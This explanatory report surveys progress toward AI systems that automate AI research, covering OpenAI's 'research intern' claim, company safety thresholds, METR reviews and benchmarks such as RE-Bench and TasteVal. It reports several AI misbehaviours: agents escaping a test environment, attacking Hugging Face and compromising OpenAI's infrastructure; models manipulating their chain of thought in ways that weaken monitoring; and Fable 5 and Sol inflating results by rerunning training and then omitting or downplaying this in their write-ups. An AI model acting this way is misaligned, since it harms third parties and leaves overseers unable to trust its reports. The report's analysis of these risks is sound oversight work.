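Some of the best evidence that agents solve real problems is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take those questions to another channel run by people. If their experiments were still broken, they would presumably have kept asking.

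### How often do the agents succeed?

OpenAI also tried to measure success directly. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks researchers had requested, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose across several of these groups from January to July 2026.

This is closer to what the definition requires than spending or running time, but OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could establish. That probably excludes many tasks whose results are a matter of judgment. Researchers also choose what to delegate. The success rate understates agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which requests agents handle well and stick to those.

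Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure counts one-line answers to questions together with rescues from completely wrong approaches. An intern that works "under human direction" could still need either kind of help.

Task length is a bigger problem for OpenAI's claim, because four to eight hours is at most one working day and the definition refers to a few days. OpenAI wrote that agents need significant steering "especially as task complexity rises", so people probably intervene more often in longer tasks.

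At OpenAI's annual developer conference on September 29, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, said that its models now finish over a third of day-long research tasks unaided (Constantin, 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*). The earlier figure covered months of work with older models, and the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways. If both figures described the same tasks, agents must have succeeded at more than two-thirds of them overall, because fewer than half of the successes in the earlier figure were unaided. Neither figure covers tasks of several days.

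Altman told 2,500 developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months. He had been less certain back then, calling the goal "plausible" and saying the company might be "totally wrong".

Overall, there is strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers routinely give agents well-defined work and that the agents often finish it with some help. But there is little evidence, beyond OpenAI's statement, that its agents can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

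### OpenAI grades its own work

The day after the announcement, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. It said the numbers were probably accurate, but noted that nobody outside the company could check them.

OpenAI acknowledged many of the weaknesses. It called its measurements preliminary and said they cover most but not all use of agents. It warned that the amount of code researchers produce is easy to count but hard to relate to progress. It also expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, so overall AI progress would probably rise more slowly than its figures.

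These caveats make the individual numbers more believable, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have left most of them out, but they don't resolve Gear Live's objection. Outsiders can read how OpenAI classified its tasks, but they can't inspect the tasks or apply a stricter standard to see how the result would change. OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by agreeing on a set of tasks and a pass rate with outside evaluators before the deadline. OpenAI does say that the law should require AI companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that the field needs shared standards of measurement.

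Gear Live suggested watching OpenAI's products instead, reasoning that if better models arrive faster than they used to, AI is speeding up AI research. Releases are public, but their timing depends on more than the pace of research. A company with more chips can release models faster without any help from agents, and a company whose research is accelerating may hold a model back. In the week of the developer conference, OpenAI shelved an update called GPT-6.1 Astra, which Altman said was a little worse on a few of its evaluations.

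### From intern to researcher

In April 2026, Pachocki gave what is still the clearest account of how the two targets differ. A researcher would work alone for longer, on a less specific request. He did not expect OpenAI to have a system that year that it could simply tell to improve its models or "go solve alignment" (work out how to make AI systems act as people intend).

In the late-data experiment, the company might tell an automated researcher only that it wants its models to learn more from the same amount of text. The researcher would have to come up with the idea itself, design the comparison and decide what to try next, all of which takes research taste. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

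OpenAI's descriptions of the 2028 target have varied in ambition. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of full automation. Heaven reported in March 2026 that he envisioned "a whole research lab in a data center", with many agents working together. In June, Altman and Pachocki published a company plan with a more modest forecast. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), they wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's own researchers. In September, OpenAI said the automated researcher would "work under human supervision" to advance both AI and alignment.

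Research could be fully automated and still supervised if people approved the goals and checked the results while AI did everything in between. The June forecast is weaker, because a system that did half of the research would meet it even if OpenAI still needed all of its human researchers. Such a system would fall well short of a superhuman AI researcher, which would let a company do without human researchers. Unless OpenAI settles on one description of its goal before March 2028, it could again announce success by a standard that outsiders did not know in advance.

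OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward the researcher it promised for 2028, but most of the evidence it has published concerns the kind of work an intern does. Agents that write more code and monitor more training runs may still be poor at choosing what to investigate. To show progress toward the 2028 target, OpenAI would need to report how agents perform when given only a broad goal.

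### Whether OpenAI can get there safely

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. An automated AI researcher would be a large step toward full RSI. OpenAI hopes such a system could also do safety research, but wrote that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. It promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard.

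OpenAI had already interrupted some work that summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release, but other research continued. Most of the computation for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6 was for testing new safety and security measures.

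On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety policy. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but that allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that the other models had been allocated almost three times as much as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that when it restricts one model, researchers find other uses for the chips. A company could therefore pause its most dangerous model without slowing its research much.

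*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published the same day as the announcement, went further than the company had. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards across companies, and he wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce those standards.

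One of his reasons bears directly on the 2028 target. OpenAI checks whether its training has worked mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any out. An automated researcher is supposed to work for long periods under human supervision, so OpenAI would rely more on supervision while its main tool for supervising models gets worse.

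Pachocki also argued for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need them to defend against other AI systems. Kahn called this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI, and found it hard to reconcile with a call for slowdowns. Training quickly and supporting slowdowns can be compatible if a company builds defensive systems only as fast as it can make them safe. But Pachocki did not explain what a company should do if a rival's AI becomes dangerous before the company can safely build its own defenses.

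He wrote that the core challenge is now to build an automated researcher in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", rather than to build one at all. In 2025 he and Altman warned that OpenAI might miss its dates because its forecasts were wrong. It could now also miss the March 2028 date because it kept its promise to slow down, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which was the reason.

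## When do AI companies' safety policies count AI research as automated?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists dangerous levels of AI capability, called thresholds, and the precautions the company intends to take at each. All three lists include AI that does AI research or greatly speeds it up. OpenAI's intern and researcher targets are similar milestones, but reaching them doesn't require the company to do anything differently.

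Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers automated AI research mainly because faster AI research could make every other danger on its list, such as help with biological weapons, develop very quickly. When Anthropic added AI research to the policy in October 2024, it feared that advances might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In 2025 it also said the main danger from AI able to do a junior researcher's job was that the AI might sabotage work inside the company, and that the danger generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model.

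### Six thresholds in three policies

Anthropic's thresholds below date from July 2026. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | What the company compares | Baseline | Measure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: substitution | Its models and its research staff | All its research scientists and engineers | AI could replace them all at a competitive cost (within a factor of 5) | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports |
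| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | The pace of AI progress with and without AI's help | The pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest it has sustained without it | Twice both baselines, plausibly due in large part to automation | As for substitution |
| OpenAI: High | Its researchers with and without the model | The same researchers in 2024 | As useful as giving each of them an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
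| OpenAI: Critical | AI and human research scientists, or the pace of progress | Human scientists, or progress in 2024 | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | The pace of AI progress before and after using the model | Historical rates | Substantially faster progress | Stronger security, and a case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
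| Google DeepMind: automation | The model and Google's AI research teams | Any such team | Full automation of the team's work at a comparable total cost | As for acceleration |

Anthropic's substitution threshold is lower than the forecasters' superhuman AI researcher, because the AI has to replace Anthropic's actual staff rather than a hypothetical staff of equally brilliant people. OpenAI's High level measures uplift. It requires every researcher to get the equivalent of a mid-career engineer, who is more experienced than an intern, so the AI intern OpenAI announced in September 2026 would not necessarily reach that level.

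The companies also differ on how much faster progress has to be. A company whose AI had doubled its pace of progress could meet Anthropic's acceleration threshold, but OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute for experiments held constant, a fivefold speed-up takes an uplift of about 19, compared with 3.5 for a doubling. OpenAI would halt development at the Critical level, while Anthropic's own plans at a doubling don't include a halt.

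OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set different thresholds in earlier versions of their policies. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, placed AI research in a broader category called model autonomy, and its example of fully autonomous research was finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency. A single discovery might have met that threshold, whereas the 2025 version requires a faster pace that lasts for months. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, covered a model that could significantly accelerate research if a leading laboratory used it widely, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The 2025 version requires that the acceleration has already happened, which is easier to establish but gives less warning.

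### How Anthropic's threshold changed

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. AI would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Such a system would resemble OpenAI's later intern. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in effective compute, which Anthropic defined as the world's most capable model gaining as much effective compute in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. It estimated the average gain at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold gain in one year (35 × 35).

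Anthropic's current policy has no entry-level threshold. The company says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but it has not done so. The policy therefore gives outsiders no formal signal until AI can replace the whole research staff or the pace of progress has doubled.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold again in April, after readers pointed out that its language about doubling the rate of progress could be clearer (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now explains in the policy that if training compute normally triples in a year and better algorithms provide another threefold gain, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which increases effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9).

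If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain in one year, which would ordinarily take three years of algorithmic progress. Cotra similarly estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall AI capabilities to advance twice as fast.

In July 2026 Anthropic addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose easy discoveries are running out and progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI. If AI restores the old pace, it has doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the forces slowing progress might keep canceling out AI's contribution. Progress must therefore be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as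 the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

This is reasonable for a threshold intended, as Anthropic put it, to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but it is a poor test of how much a company depends on its AI. The researchers in the example rely on AI for half of their progress. They could be as exposed to sabotage, and understand their own systems as badly, as if the same AI had doubled the visible pace.

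### What crossing it commits Anthropic to

Before February 2026, crossing a threshold meant Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic gave up that promise because it thought a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that the promise was never as binding as it looked, because the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

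For the AI research threshold, Anthropic now mostly lists work it intends to do. It plans ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It will also test its models' tendencies systematically and try to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so.

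A separate column of Anthropic's policy recommends much stricter measures for every frontier developer at the same threshold. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that not even its chief executive could use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that its models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards unilaterally.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If competitors are close behind and less careful, neither promise applies. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

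### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it states whether it thinks it has crossed its thresholds. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and accepted the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

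Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noted that people tend to be poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more fundamental problem was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

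METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a field of research. This is decent evidence that the model was safe, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model, and waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a bad way to assess more capable models. After Anthropic prepared changes to the report, an updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

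Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August assessed the company's models as of July 15, a week after the revised threshold took effect. These included Model 2, an unreleased system that appeared to be more powerful than the best model Anthropic sold, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably accelerated its research, but by less than a factor of 2, which did not meet the threshold. However, the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

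The private version of the report, which METR was able to read, gave a less reassuring central estimate of just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

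METR was right about the wording. "Less than two" accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how easily it could be wrong. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR put the pace in October 2026 at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times.

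METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. But Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it in July.

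### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US securities regulator gave its latest position. Zinner compared three versions. The first, from October 26, 2026, warned investors that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, the company added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

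*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the November 2 filing also said Anthropic had no plan to have Claude design and build future frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

On November 6, the day after METR published its findings, Cotra went further than either organization and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She based this on METR's public evidence and the wording of Anthropic's policy. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

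Four days later, Anthropic announced in another amendment that it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a safety document that accompanies a new model) that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

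Anthropic and Cotra both hold that the company has met the threshold, but Cotra relied on progress that had already happened, while Anthropic relied partly on progress it expected. The policy allows either basis, because Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling.

It makes sense to base an early warning on forecasts. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the company has already done the research behind them, so a threshold based only on observations will usually trigger late. But outsiders can't check this forecast. The filing names no future models and gives neither the size nor the date of the acceleration Anthropic expects. Anthropic also had METR withhold its forecasts for future models, along with what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls a majority of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it did this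 because the information could help other developers accelerate.

Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2, and the July version of the policy was still in force. Two days earlier, according to Eadicicco (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause goes beyond the plans Anthropic lists for the threshold. But the threshold concerns what AI does inside the company, and a pause on releases does not by itself stop Anthropic from using new models for research.

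### Twice as fast as what?

Whether Cotra was right about progress up to October depends mostly on the baseline. METR compared the year to October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. The policy partly guards against this by requiring a comparison with the *fastest* extended progress Anthropic has made without much help from AI. If an earlier series of models improved faster than the average for METR's period, doubling that average would not be enough.

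AI may also have contributed to progress in 2024 and 2025. If so, METR's baseline is too high, and Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was more than double what people alone had achieved. These two errors have opposite effects, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is larger.

Doubling the old pace may not double the policy's other baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace by October. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors, such as hiring, contributed 0.2. Assuming these contributions simply add up, progress without AI would now run at 1.2. The new pace is only about 1.7 times that baseline, and Anthropic would need a pace of 2.4 to double it.

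On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's observed progress had doubled but did not clearly meet the threshold as written. In her short summary of the threshold, Cotra mentions only the historical baseline, which is easier to meet in this example. METR's estimates are uncertain enough that she could still be right, and a small further acceleration would make the distinction irrelevant. The example mainly shows how much the answer can depend on the baseline, even when the measured pace is the same.

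OpenAI avoids some of these problems by using 2024 as a fixed baseline. Anyone can look up which models OpenAI released that year, and the comparison does not shift as AI takes over more of the work. But OpenAI still has to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips and staff, and decide which improvements count as a new generation.

### Who makes the determination?

Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself determines when the threshold is met. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgment on each risk report and on any resulting decisions about developing or releasing models. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

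The Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders. According to Brinsa, he responded to METR's assessment by agreeing that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but he thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Anthropic's policy holds outside reviewers to a stricter standard of independence than the people who decide. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, a rule that would disqualify its founders. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, as it did twice in 2026, but it cannot overrule the company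 or publish confidential evidence to support its case.

The company that applies the threshold can also change it. Anthropic revised this one in April and again in July 2026. It explained both changes, and used the July revision to answer a real question. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the revised definitions under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". A rule of that kind lets a company correct a badly designed threshold, but makes it hard for anyone else to predict when the rule will apply.

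Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the threshold. In November it announced that it had, although its policy would have let it wait for clearer evidence. A company about to sell shares has reasons to disclose such a risk, since investors could sue over an omission, but also to advertise how fast its research is moving. 杨 notes that the disclosures both supported Anthropic's claim to a technical advantage and warned investors of new safety constraints.

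The basis for the determination may also affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review. Its policy requires a full one whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. The November determination rests on the company's overall pace and on models it has not yet named. If Anthropic keeps judging each existing model to be below the threshold, it could have met the threshold as a company without having a model that requires the review.

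## How well do AI systems do AI research when tested?

AI systems now beat skilled people at many research tasks in which someone else sets the goal and a program scores each attempt. In one test with 24 human experts, the best model also chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did. AI has done much worse when it had to invent a method or answer an open question, although those tests used older models.

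### Engineering toward a fixed goal

Engineering is the easiest part of research to score. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, such as speeding up a script that adjusts a trained model. A program scores every solution, so METR could compare people and agents on the same problems with the same amount of time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts moved slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents of 2024 found improvements quickly but gained less from extra time than people did.

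Anthropic runs a similar test on each model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

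This result doesn't mean Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person, because Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get with more than eight hours. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so there is no reason to expect the same gain in a real training run. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all took the same test.

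A faster result also doesn't require a new idea. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the contest's records to separate shallow improvements from deep ones. One of the deep ones is Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which came from human research in October 2024 and cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The same essay describes an AI system that beat the best human versions of a small program used in AlphaFold, a model of protein structure, by more than 15%. The engineers who had set that task thought the AI's strategy was similar to the best humans' strategy, "but executed better". Single successes like this are hard to generalize from because people mostly report the cases in which AI succeeded, as METR (2026) points out.

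The AI company Prime Intellect ran a speedrun without internet access because it suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had relied too much on existing entries. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes another contest, in which models had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 improved on the previous best solution, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes.

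Agents already do better on short optimization problems than a skilled person does in a working day. These results bear on the superhuman coder milestone, but each problem is self-contained and comes with a way to check the answer, unlike much of a superhuman coder's work.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and having models attempt the same ones. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that the time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

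By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR tested Mythos Preview, it could establish only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

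Scoring had also become harder. METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain behavior by the model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information's coverage, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon of the best models is doubling every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, so the new figures depend on those estimates being right. A model with a one-week time horizon still fails about half of all week-long tasks, so someone has to check its work to find the failures.

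The update also covered work that a program can't easily score. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* detected faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply.

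METR's result is some of the best outside evidence for OpenAI's claim because it extends to tasks that take a human a work week. That is longer than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern, whereas the success rates OpenAI has published for its own researchers' tasks cover at most a day of human work. METR's evidence would be stronger if the tasks were all research and the success rate were well above 50%.

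### Choosing the next experiment

A time horizon is weak evidence of whether a model can decide what to try. Anthropic tested a small part of that skill using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

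The researchers were bound to do badly in this comparison, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when they went wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, the 64% and 20% rates would imply that the model has the better idea at about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Such a model could offer useful second opinions, but a company would probably do worse if it let the model make the decisions.

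In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whole series of decisions. They wrote eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences, and kept them secret so that no model could train on them. The model under test proposes an experiment, reads the result and proposes another. In every run, the same separate coding agent writes and executes the code, so a model can't make up for poor experiments with good engineering. Each run gets 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and can last up to 120 hours in total.

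Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half as much chip time gets a multiplier of 2.

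Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which is like reaching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. It refused to do one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and its 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including pay.

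The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets their average attempt against the best human one. But the problems favor the models, because each comes with a quick and reliable score. To find out how much the score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it from two models on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to be confident of the drop, and the experts, who always had scores, might also have done worse without them.

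Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled about every 15 months throughout. So the recent jump is mostly in how soon models reach a good result. Models have also become better at using extra time, which was a weakness in RE-Bench's 2024 tests. After 30 hours of chip time, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs could still improve, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

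The experts were better at telling real gains from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. In the late-data experiment, that would mean treating a slightly higher score as a real gain without checking whether it was luck.

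A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can use the chip time for a less predictable one. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. The models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Progress on prediction is therefore much slower than one might expect from the three-month doubling.

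An AI can beat experts on TasteVal without inventing anything major. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to sort 540 of the tested models' final submissions by novelty, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a known method in some way.

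TasteVal is most relevant to the superhuman AI researcher milestone, but beating the best of a few experts on each problem is easier than matching a whole staff of top researchers. TasteVal also doesn't test how well a system chooses problems, which is a large part of research taste.

Agents had more freedom in the safety project mentioned earlier, which Anthropic published in April 2026. They had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, but they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Like TasteVal,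 the project shows how well agents can search for improvements once people have chosen the problem and how to score it.

### Inventing a method and answering an open question

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task that Epoch AI set. Agents still had to improve a score, but they had to use a new method. For comparison, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

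On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and the transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Researchers using such agents would have to check every result, which would take up much of the time the agents saved.

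Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score as well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write its own paper on each. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables encounters data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI computation, additional chip time for experiments and full access to the web.

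The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

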